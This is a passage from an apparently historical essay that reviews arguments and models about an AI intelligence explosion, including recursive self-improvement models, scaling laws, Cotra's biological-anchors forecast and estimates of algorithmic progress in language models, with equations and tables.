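He favoured the third, and human evolution was one of his main reasons. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had apparently not become drastically harder to find. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". *Why AI may not foom* adds that evolution could also enlarge the brain, pack in more neurons and benefit from cooked food, whereas an AI confined to its existing computers could improve only its software.

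### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the same problem as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Dividing the first by the second gives the rate of improvement almost by definition, so whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on how both change as the system improves.

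The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures follow from a short equation. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, starting at 1. People supply one unit of design effort, the system supplies *I* units, and recalcitrance is 1/*I*, so improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter:

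dI/dt = a × I × (1 + I)

The constant *a* is set so that people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. The cases in the table differ only in how recalcitrance behaves.

| Recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 15.4 months | About 2,100 years |

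The first doublings are only months apart, so even a close observer might not be able to tell which row the system was in. Bostrom chose the top row because of Moore's law. If engineers had doubled computing power every 18 months with roughly constant effort, each unit of improvement must have been getting easier. Whether their effort was constant later became a main point in Thorstad's criticism.

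### How fast algorithms had improved

*Why AI may not foom* used the history of AI research to estimate how fast an AI could improve itself. An AI exactly as capable as all the world's AI researchers together would at first make progress only as fast as they do. If they had taken eighty years to build it, making equal progress each year, the AI would need about 55 years (the essay says 58) to double its own quality. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that progress had been linear. If researchers had instead been doubling the quality of software every two years, the AI would start at that pace.

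Actual rates of improvement therefore mattered. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected readily available data on them for Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning.

| Task | Improvement | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
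| Boolean satisfiability | 5 to 15% a year | Little, since contests used similar machines |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year | Roughly half, very uncertain |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year | Roughly half |
| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | Varied | Roughly half |
| Mixed integer programming, a planning method | Speed doubled each year | None, since tests used modern machines |
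| Machine learning | Accuracy rose ever more slowly | Not separated |

Overall, she estimated that gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, which means algorithms accounted for a third to a half of all progress. Improvement was usually incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, which fits Hanson's picture of many small contributions.

Grace's cleanest data came from the satisfiability contests, with 190,074 timings from 2007, 2009 and 2011. On 189 problems that appeared in consecutive contests, the best programs needed 35 percent less time after two years, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Records that the computer scientist João Marques-Silva chose to illustrate progress show much faster improvement. The time to solve one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001. Grace warned that people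 tend to report the algorithms that have improved most, a bias that also affected her physics and planning examples.

Chess shows why it is hard to separate software progress from hardware progress. One old estimate was that a computer six times as fast could search one move deeper, which was worth about 200 rating points. By that estimate, hardware would account for all the progress from 1978 to 1989. Grace found that implausible, since the 2006 program Rybka was about 200 points weaker than its own later version on equal hardware. In 2008 a Swedish rating group switched to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many processor cores and a newer operating system, and ratings rose by 120 points. After subtracting estimates for the other changes, Grace attributed between 0 and 30 points to the faster processors, compared with the 60 that chess enthusiasts usually estimated.

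Subtracting hardware gains from total progress shows how much better a new program is on the same machine, but its author may have needed faster machines to invent and test it. Part of the "software" half may then be an indirect result of hardware, so even a perfect subtraction would not settle how closely algorithms follow hardware. Grace also measured mostly results, because it is hard to know how many people worked on a problem or how much they borrowed from others. Her figures show how fast human research progressed, but not how that speed would change with ten times as many researchers.

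### Naam's square roots

In 2014 the novelist Ramez Naam argued that self-improvement would fade because minds get harder to design too quickly as their intelligence increases. He told Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity* that he did not doubt smarter-than-human machines were possible. Many real problems become much harder as they grow. Chemists, for example, still struggle to simulate large molecules, although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

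He got 70 percent because the square root of 2 is 1.41, which is about 70 percent of 2. But by the same rule, a team with an intelligence of 1 could only build a machine with an intelligence of 1. Since his team had built one with an intelligence of 2, the rule needs a constant:

next intelligence = 2 × √(designer's intelligence)

The sequence now runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. Naam was right that the process fades but wrong about the decline, because each machine builds a better one. The result depends heavily on the exponent, which is 1/2 for a square root.

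| Exponent | Intelligence after ten generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.83 | Levels off at 2.83 |
| 1/2 | 3.995 | Levels off at 4 |
| 0.9 | 91 | Levels off at 1,024 |
| 1 | 1,024 | Doubles every generation |
| 1.1 | About 63,000 | Grows ever faster |

In a second post, Naam said that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. This holds for every exponent below 1, but a process that levels off at a thousand times human ability would offer little reassurance. The level also depends on the constant. If the team could build a machine ten times as intelligent as itself, the square-root rule would level off at 100 times the team's intelligence. Nobody knew the exponent or the constant. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, the writer William Hertling (2014) compared the question to estimating how many alien civilisations exist, which also depends on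 several poorly known probabilities.

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, disputed almost every step of Naam's argument. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard hard problem, yet programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Naam had cited protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially hard, but AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, later predicted many protein structures by learning from known ones without simulating all the physics.

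Gwern also argued that a small advantage can have large effects. Going by their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If it won 94 percent of its games, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although each added neuron may well have contributed less than the one before, humans still came to dominate the planet.

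These examples show that a hard problem doesn't keep AI weak, but not that self-improvement accelerates. Gwern's most useful point on that question is that Naam held computing power fixed. Suppose the work a designer can do is its intelligence multiplied by its computing power, and computing power doubles with each generation. The square-root rule then gives intelligence levels of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Difficulty still rises with the square of intelligence, but growth no longer fades. That growth depends on the hardware, so if computing power takes two years to double, intelligence does too.

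### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad made the most thorough philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. He thought the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people needed far better evidence than anyone had offered. He noted that rapid growth often stops. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

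Chalmers supported his case for an intelligence explosion by pointing out that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Thorstad answered that this was a single example from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, and that it couldn't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement.

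Thorstad's main argument was that good ideas get harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. Thorstad thought AI researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

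He also argued that exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear gains in performance, such as in chess ratings. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because every 400 rating points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. As Grace observed, progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another. But Thorstad was right to ask which measure of intelligence is supposed to rise in an explosion, and Bostrom's ratio doesn't specify one.

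The eighteenfold rise refutes Bostrom's assumption of constant effort, but it is far too small to stop a feedback loop. If chips doubled in power every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times, and each doubling took only about 14 percent more work than the last. Ideas got harder to find, but chips improved much faster than the difficulty grew. With the same 14 percent increase at each step, the total time in Yudkowsky's doubling series rises from 4 years to about 4.7.

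The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the general condition, using a model that economists developed to describe diminishing returns to research:

dA/dt = δ × L�λ × A¹⁻ᵝ

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive that labour is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth falls below exponential, as Thorstad would expect. But if AI does the research, twice the efficiency means twice the labour from the same computers. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes:

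dA/dt = constant × A¹⁺λ⁻ᵝ

Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.7, a β of 0.5 gives an exponent of 1.2 and growth speeds up, while a β of 0.9 gives an exponent of 0.8 and growth slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's evidence that they do cannot by itself rule out an explosion. The ratio of λ to β is the *r* that researchers try to estimate in later models of AI research.

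This answers Thorstad's main argument better than it answers his warning about bottlenecks. In the equation, labour alone sets the pace, but AI researchers may also have to wait for experiments, and the doubling series leaves out the time needed to build a chip factory. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless each trip round the loop eventually takes almost no time. Without that, growth could still be faster than exponential. He also points out that *A* measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which might never produce the vastly superior minds that Thorstad doubted.

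## 2012 to 2023: deep learning tests the claim that computing power sets the pace

Models of self-improvement usually start from an AI that can already do research. Deep learning gave people a way to test the separate question of whether cheap computing would ever produce one. Deep learning means training artificial neural networks with many layers, where each layer works on the output of the one before. Most of its central ideas were decades old when it began to succeed, and researchers could improve its results by adding computing power and data. That is close to what Moravec had predicted in 1976.

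### An old method on new chips

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best entry.

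Krizhevsky's team trained AlexNet by backpropagation and built it with layers that detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture. Researchers had been using both techniques since the 1980s. But the team also had 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics cards, chips made for video games that perform many simple operations at once. The cards cost about $500 each, and the training took less than a week. The team wrote that its results could be improved simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets.

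This is one of the best examples for the hardware argument, but the team also needed ideas. They used a simpler rule for how each unit responds, which made training several times faster. They switched off units at random during training so the network couldn't simply memorise its examples, and worked out how to split one network between two graphics cards. Other researchers had also organised thousands of online workers to label the photographs, a job that faster chips would not have done.

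### More money as well as cheaper chips

"AI and Compute", an analysis OpenAI published in May 2018, found that the computing power used by the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown about elevenfold a year. Under Moore's law, computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, so better chips could explain only a small part of this growth.

*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from 2019, describes two replies. Ryan Carey pointed out that the computing power a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the trend. Most of the growth came from companies spending more, which he thought even Google and Amazon could keep up for only about two and a half years. Ben Garfinkel thought the finding was bad news for AI, because if recent progress had taken such an enormous increase in computing power, each unit of it had achieved less than people assumed.

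Carey was right that the trend would break. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used about 10²³ operations in October 2017. If growth had continued at elevenfold a year, the largest project of mid-2020 would have used several hundred times as many, but OpenAI's language model GPT-3 also used roughly 10²³. Growth then resumed at a slower pace.

This matters for the hardware argument because its second premise is that computing power becomes *cheap*. In the 2010s, AI researchers got much of their extra computing power because someone was willing to pay for it. Moravec had doubted in 1998 that anyone would be, but once neural networks began to work, people paid for the computing power well before it became cheap.

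Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave the best-known statement of the new mood in his short essay "The Bitter Lesson" in March 2019. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, the most effective methods had proved to be general ones that can use ever more computing power, above all search and learning. Researchers kept trying to build in their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision. This helped at first and satisfied them personally, but simpler methods on bigger computers eventually did better. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that image networks work partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, a form of built-in knowledge that saved a great deal of computing. Sutton's lesson is also advice about which ideas to look for, so it does not imply that researchers can do without ideas.

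Andrej Karpathy, who helped to found OpenAI, recalled in a comment reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024) that around 2011 progress seemed limited by algorithms, and he wasn't sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger. GPT-3 changed his mind, because training a bigger version was enough to make it better at many practical tasks. He said he would now know exactly what to do with the bigger computer, "and then I'd ask for more". He had come to see better algorithms as a bonus, though he added that this might not last forever.

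His story supports both sides. By 2020 computing power did set the pace, as Moravec had said. But in 2011, a year before AlexNet, the same offer was little help to a capable researcher because he didn't know of a method that could use the computing power.

### What a scaling law measures

A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in seven.

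In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reported that loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. A formula of this kind is called a *scaling law*. If *C* is the computing power used for training, spent in the best way, and *C₀* is a constant, theirs was:

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)⁰·⁰⁵

Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Halving it takes about a million times as much.

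Kaplan's team also gave advice about how to spend a larger budget. With ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times bigger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that this was wrong. Model and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their formula has separate terms for the number of adjustable numbers in the model, called parameters (*N*), and the number of training tokens (*D*):

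loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 ÷ D⁰·²⁸

The 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99, and for Chinchilla it gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Chinchilla also did better on most tests of ability and needed about a quarter as much computing power to run. Training a smaller model on more data brought this improvement without faster chips, although finding the right balance took hundreds of experiments.

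The same formula shows what happens if a developer keeps buying computing power and divides it evenly.

| Computing power | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's budget | 1.937 | |
| 10 times | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100 times | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 times | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Lowering a model's loss takes hard work rather than inspiration. Each step costs ten times as much as the last and lowers the loss by about 30 percent less, but a company can roughly predict the gain before it pays. No earlier version of the hardware argument offered that predictability.

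The formula does not predict what a model with a loss of 1.8 will be able to do. Most tokens are easy to guess, and a tiny average gain may come from the few that decide whether a proof or program is correct. So returns that shrink when measured by loss may not shrink when measured by useful work.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure and a hundredth of Bostrom's. Like Bostrom, he relied most on counting signals between cells, but he thought a neuron sends only 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average, while Bostrom had assumed about 100. Multiplying Carlsmith's rate by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

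Carlsmith also tried Moravec's method again and got a higher estimate. The retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object will be and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output put the retina alone at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gave this little weight because such networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

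Physics suggests a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary computer operations per second. The limit isn't strict, because the brain may not work by anything like those operations, but Carlsmith gave less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second.

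All these figures concern running the right program, and Carlsmith warned that creating it might be extremely hard. But he noted that training in machine learning turns computing power and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. A forecaster can therefore try to estimate how many operations it would take to *find* the program. This was a start on the model of software progress that Armstrong had asked for.

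### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, made the attempt in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined it as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

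Her main method starts with a model that uses 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, because she expected artificial designs to be somewhat less efficient. Such a model might have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The cost of training it is then:

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

She used scaling laws to estimate how many more examples a bigger model needs. She was least sure about the middle term, the *horizon length*, which is roughly how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback is immediate when predicting the next word but may take years when running a company. If each example takes a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times as much computation. Her median estimates ran from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on the horizon.

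She compared these with other "anchors" from biology. Repeating all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The cheapest anchor was the computation that one brain performs while growing up:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

A billion seconds is about 32 years. Here is that total beside the computation used to train actual models. The last two figures are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, because the developers have not published their own.

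| Model | Training operations | Compared with 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | One-third |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |

The largest models of 2026 have probably used even more computation. Developers passed the lifetime figure between 2020 and 2023, but GPT-4 was not equivalent to an adult. It still came much closer than Blue Gene/L, which passed Moravec's estimate for the brain in 2005, when no one had a program that would make it intelligent. GPT-4 could write working code and hold a conversation on almost any subject. It was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which suggests that people learn more from each example.

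Cotra had expected something like this. Evolution has already shaped how a baby's brain learns, so she gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent of the weight. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, her median for that anchor after adjustments was about 10²⁸, 20 times more than Grok 4 used.

A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so a training run of 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. To turn operations into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of an operation would halve every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the number needed every two to three years, and that companies would spend far more. Combining all the anchors, she estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

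### "An unknown key does not open an unknown lock"

Yudkowsky, who had himself once dated AI by extending the hardware trend, attacked this method in a December 2021 essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. A human brain uses about 20 watts, he wrote, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that the energy comparison is silly because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that people take the computation comparison seriously only because they understand so little about either.

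This is a good objection to treating the number of operations a brain performs as the number AI requires, but a weaker one to treating it as a number that would be enough. Carlsmith compared the brain to an old bridge, whose bricks you can count to learn how many are enough to cross the river, though a better engineer might use fewer. But knowing that some design works with that many bricks is little help if nobody can find it, so the argument still depends on how quickly people find good methods once they have the computing power to run them.

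Yudkowsky thought history showed that researchers do not find new methods on schedule. At Cotra's rate, methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If greater efficiency were the only change, someone should be able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and about 50 times the computing power. He thought this was plainly false, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers, and a computer 50 times faster would not have made up for what they did not know.

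Mark Xu, commenting on the essay, gave an answer that keeps much of the hardware argument. He suggested that each algorithm benefits from more computing power up to a point, after which extra power achieves little. Old and new algorithms may perform about equally well on small computers, and the new one's main advantage is that it keeps improving on large ones. On this view, most of the gains still come from hardware, but new algorithms make them possible.

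Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, compared the contributions of hardware and software in chess. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have let it win for less than a thousandth of the money. By that test, hardware had contributed far more. But software looks more important if the goal is to match a 2015 program, because the old algorithms basically can't do so on any computer. The answer depends on whether the goal is to do an old task more cheaply or to do a new one at all. The second goal matters more for the hardware argument, since nobody has yet built the AI it predicts.

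Shulman thought that researchers usually develop new approaches once they have enough computing power to tinker with them. He noted that computing power had grown by many factors of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He also admitted that if two inputs rise together perfectly, their history can't show which one did more. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that Xu's defence has to assume people always find roughly the best algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists. This is a version of premise 3 that one could in principle check.

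Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism seemed directed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make. Yudkowsky also made a bolder claim, that Cotra's dates were probably too late. That claim had weaker support in 2021, because earlier hardware forecasts, including his own, had mostly been too early.

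### The number that was wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, giving it a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her most important reason was that AI might not need to do all of science first. If it could automate most of AI research, it could help with the rest, and this feedback loop would reduce the computing power that people had to buy. She had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much computing power a dollar could buy in 2020.

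Chinchilla, by contrast, pushed Cotra's forecast later. As *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* records, her report had assumed that the data a model needs grows as N⁰·⁸, where N is its number of parameters, and Hoffmann's team found that it should grow as N. If both rules agree at GPT-3's size, a model with 1,700 times as many parameters needs more than four times as much data under the new rule as under the old one. The discovery made training cheaper, but it delayed the forecast because Cotra had fixed the model's size by analogy with the brain. Someone who doubts that analogy can assume a smaller model trained on more data, and the discovery then brings AI closer.

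Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compared Cotra's forecast with what had happened. She had been close on company spending and the price of computing. But she had expected methods to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200 percent. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, AI's effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, a difference of more than 200 times over five years. When John Crox put the measured figures into a later version of the model, its forecast was 2030.

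Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of her forecast she had spent the least time on. Her main source, a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, found that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because no one could yet practise directly on transformative AI. But AlexNet's task was becoming easy by then, and efficiency seems to improve faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered. The best hardware-based forecast of its time therefore got the hardware roughly right but misjudged how quickly methods would improve.

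Yudkowsky's defenders were harsher. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that averaging several guesses works only if the guesses have some connection to the truth, and that Yudkowsky, unlike Cotra, had the direction right. It also gives much of the credit for recent progress to *test-time computing* (letting a trained model do more calculation before it answers), which Cotra's model did not include. One commenter replied that the extra calculation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median suggested, but he had expected a new approach to cause this, and so far the speed-up has come mostly from deep learning.

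### Moravec's date

Moravec forecast in 1998 that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. He was right about speed, by his own estimate that matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. According to Carlsmith, a chip that could reach this speed cost about $10,000 in 2020. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5080, a graphics card that reaches about the same speed in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. Its list price was $999, not including the rest of the computer.

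Other estimates of the brain's computing power change the date. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, $1,000 will buy Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second in about 2033 and Bostrom's 10¹⁷ in about 2050. Memory is a bigger problem. Moravec thought matching the brain would take about 100 million megabytes, several thousand times the 16,000 on that card.

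In a passage that MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything* quotes, he also compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a slowly rising flood that would cover more of it as machines improved. Arithmetic was in the lowlands and already under water. Theorem proving and chess were in the foothills, and the highest peaks were movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

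The order has held up fairly well. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra looked back in August at her forecasts for the year. AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. One model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But she found no sign that AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, and she wasn't sure about a child's birthday party. AI was passing her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted in January.

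Moravec was less right about why this would happen. He expected progress to come only with $1,000 machines, but companies spent far more than the price of a 1998 supercomputer to train a single model, because they could then copy it as often as they liked. Villa, who thought an expensive machine could be worth buying, was more accurate.

Running a trained model takes surprisingly little computing power. Cotra guesses that a frontier model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 100 tokens per second, one copy would need 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, less than half of Moravec's figure for a brain. The 10²⁶ operations used in a training run could run that copy for about 80,000 years. For these models, Vinge was right about the computing power needed to find the program, and there is a hardware overhang as soon as training ends. If training took three months, the same machines could in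 principle run some 300,000 copies at once.

### What still took ideas

GPT-3 depended on the *transformer*, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Earlier language networks read text one word at a time and tended to lose track of what came long before. A transformer lets each token draw directly on the earlier ones, and in training it can work on every position in a passage at once, which suits graphics chips well. Its inventors were looking for a design that would train quickly on the machines they had. Hardware therefore helped decide which idea succeeded, as Shulman would expect, but a company could not have obtained the transformer in 2012 just by doubling its budget.

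Raw language models also needed further work before most people could use them. A model that predicts text may continue a question with more questions, because questions often appear in lists. Researchers learned to train models on people's judgments of which answers were better, and later to reward them for working through a problem step by step. Neither method follows from a scaling law, which describes only how well a given kind of model predicts text.

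In 2022 Cotra saw little evidence that larger training runs had enabled AI to learn a long, unfamiliar skill from as few examples as a person needs. She thought AI might speed up its own development without this ability. In 2026 she thought Anthropic's model Claude was learning Pokémon with less computing power than a ten-year-old's brain would use, though the game is old and popular, so Claude's training data may have included a lot about it.

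## 2024 and 2025: measuring how much algorithmic progress comes from more computing power

Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because AI methods became more efficient much faster than she expected. In 2024 and 2025, several groups tried to measure that improvement and find its sources. The sources matter for the hardware argument because most of a new method's apparent benefit may come from the bigger machines that people run it on.

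### How to measure a better method

Researchers choose a level of performance and compare the computing power that two methods need to reach it:

gain = operations the old method needs ÷ operations the new method needs

The most direct way to compare progress in software and hardware is to run new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for Boolean satisfiability, one of the tasks in Grace's 2013 survey. Programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, so software and hardware had contributed about equally to progress over those two decades.

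The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the task and the level of performance chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how quickly the computing power needed to classify photographs had fallen. It halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84 percent, and about every three weeks for 88 percent, which was near the best that anyone had achieved.

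### A halving every eight months

Ho's team made the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models. They gathered results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, about 231 of which had enough detail to use. Each model had a score for predicting text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

The team then made one change to the scaling law that Hoffmann's team had found. In their version, each parameter and each token of training text counts for a little more every year, as if later models were bigger and trained on more text than they really were. The size of this yearly increase is their estimate of progress. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they concluded that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

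At that pace, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. The computing power developers used grew about a millionfold over the same years. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better methods.

The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation, because no two models in the dataset differed in efficiency by even a factor of 10,000. The formula assumes that an innovation helps equally at every scale, and it can't separate better methods from better training text. Shulman's warning about history also applies, because bigger machines and better methods arrived together.

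Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a further problem with the formula. It assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods, but some have better methods than others, and this affects how much data they choose to use. Suppose a laboratory with excellent methods can beat its rivals with a modest amount of data, so it collects no more. A formula that ignores the quality of its methods will underestimate how useful data is and attribute some of data's contribution to the passage of time.

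There is some sign that this happened. The exponent for data is about 0.04 in the formula that Ho's team fitted, but about 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the estimate could be about nine times too high, and a halving every eight months would become a halving every six years. With the exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann's team originally published, the estimate would be seven times too high. Whitfill calls this comparison a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The estimate could also be too low, if the laboratories with the most data tend to have the best methods too. Anson Ho, writing later for Epoch AI, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

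Newer estimates are mostly higher, but no more certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They looked at families of models that share a training recipe to see how much ability rises with computing power alone, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. In their central estimate, the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year. The estimate was fourfold when they relied on Meta's Llama 2 models and twentyfold when they relied on Llama 3.1. Ho's own best guess, which includes the training that follows text prediction, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

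The rate is lower for an easier standard. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the amount of training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

### Removing one innovation at a time

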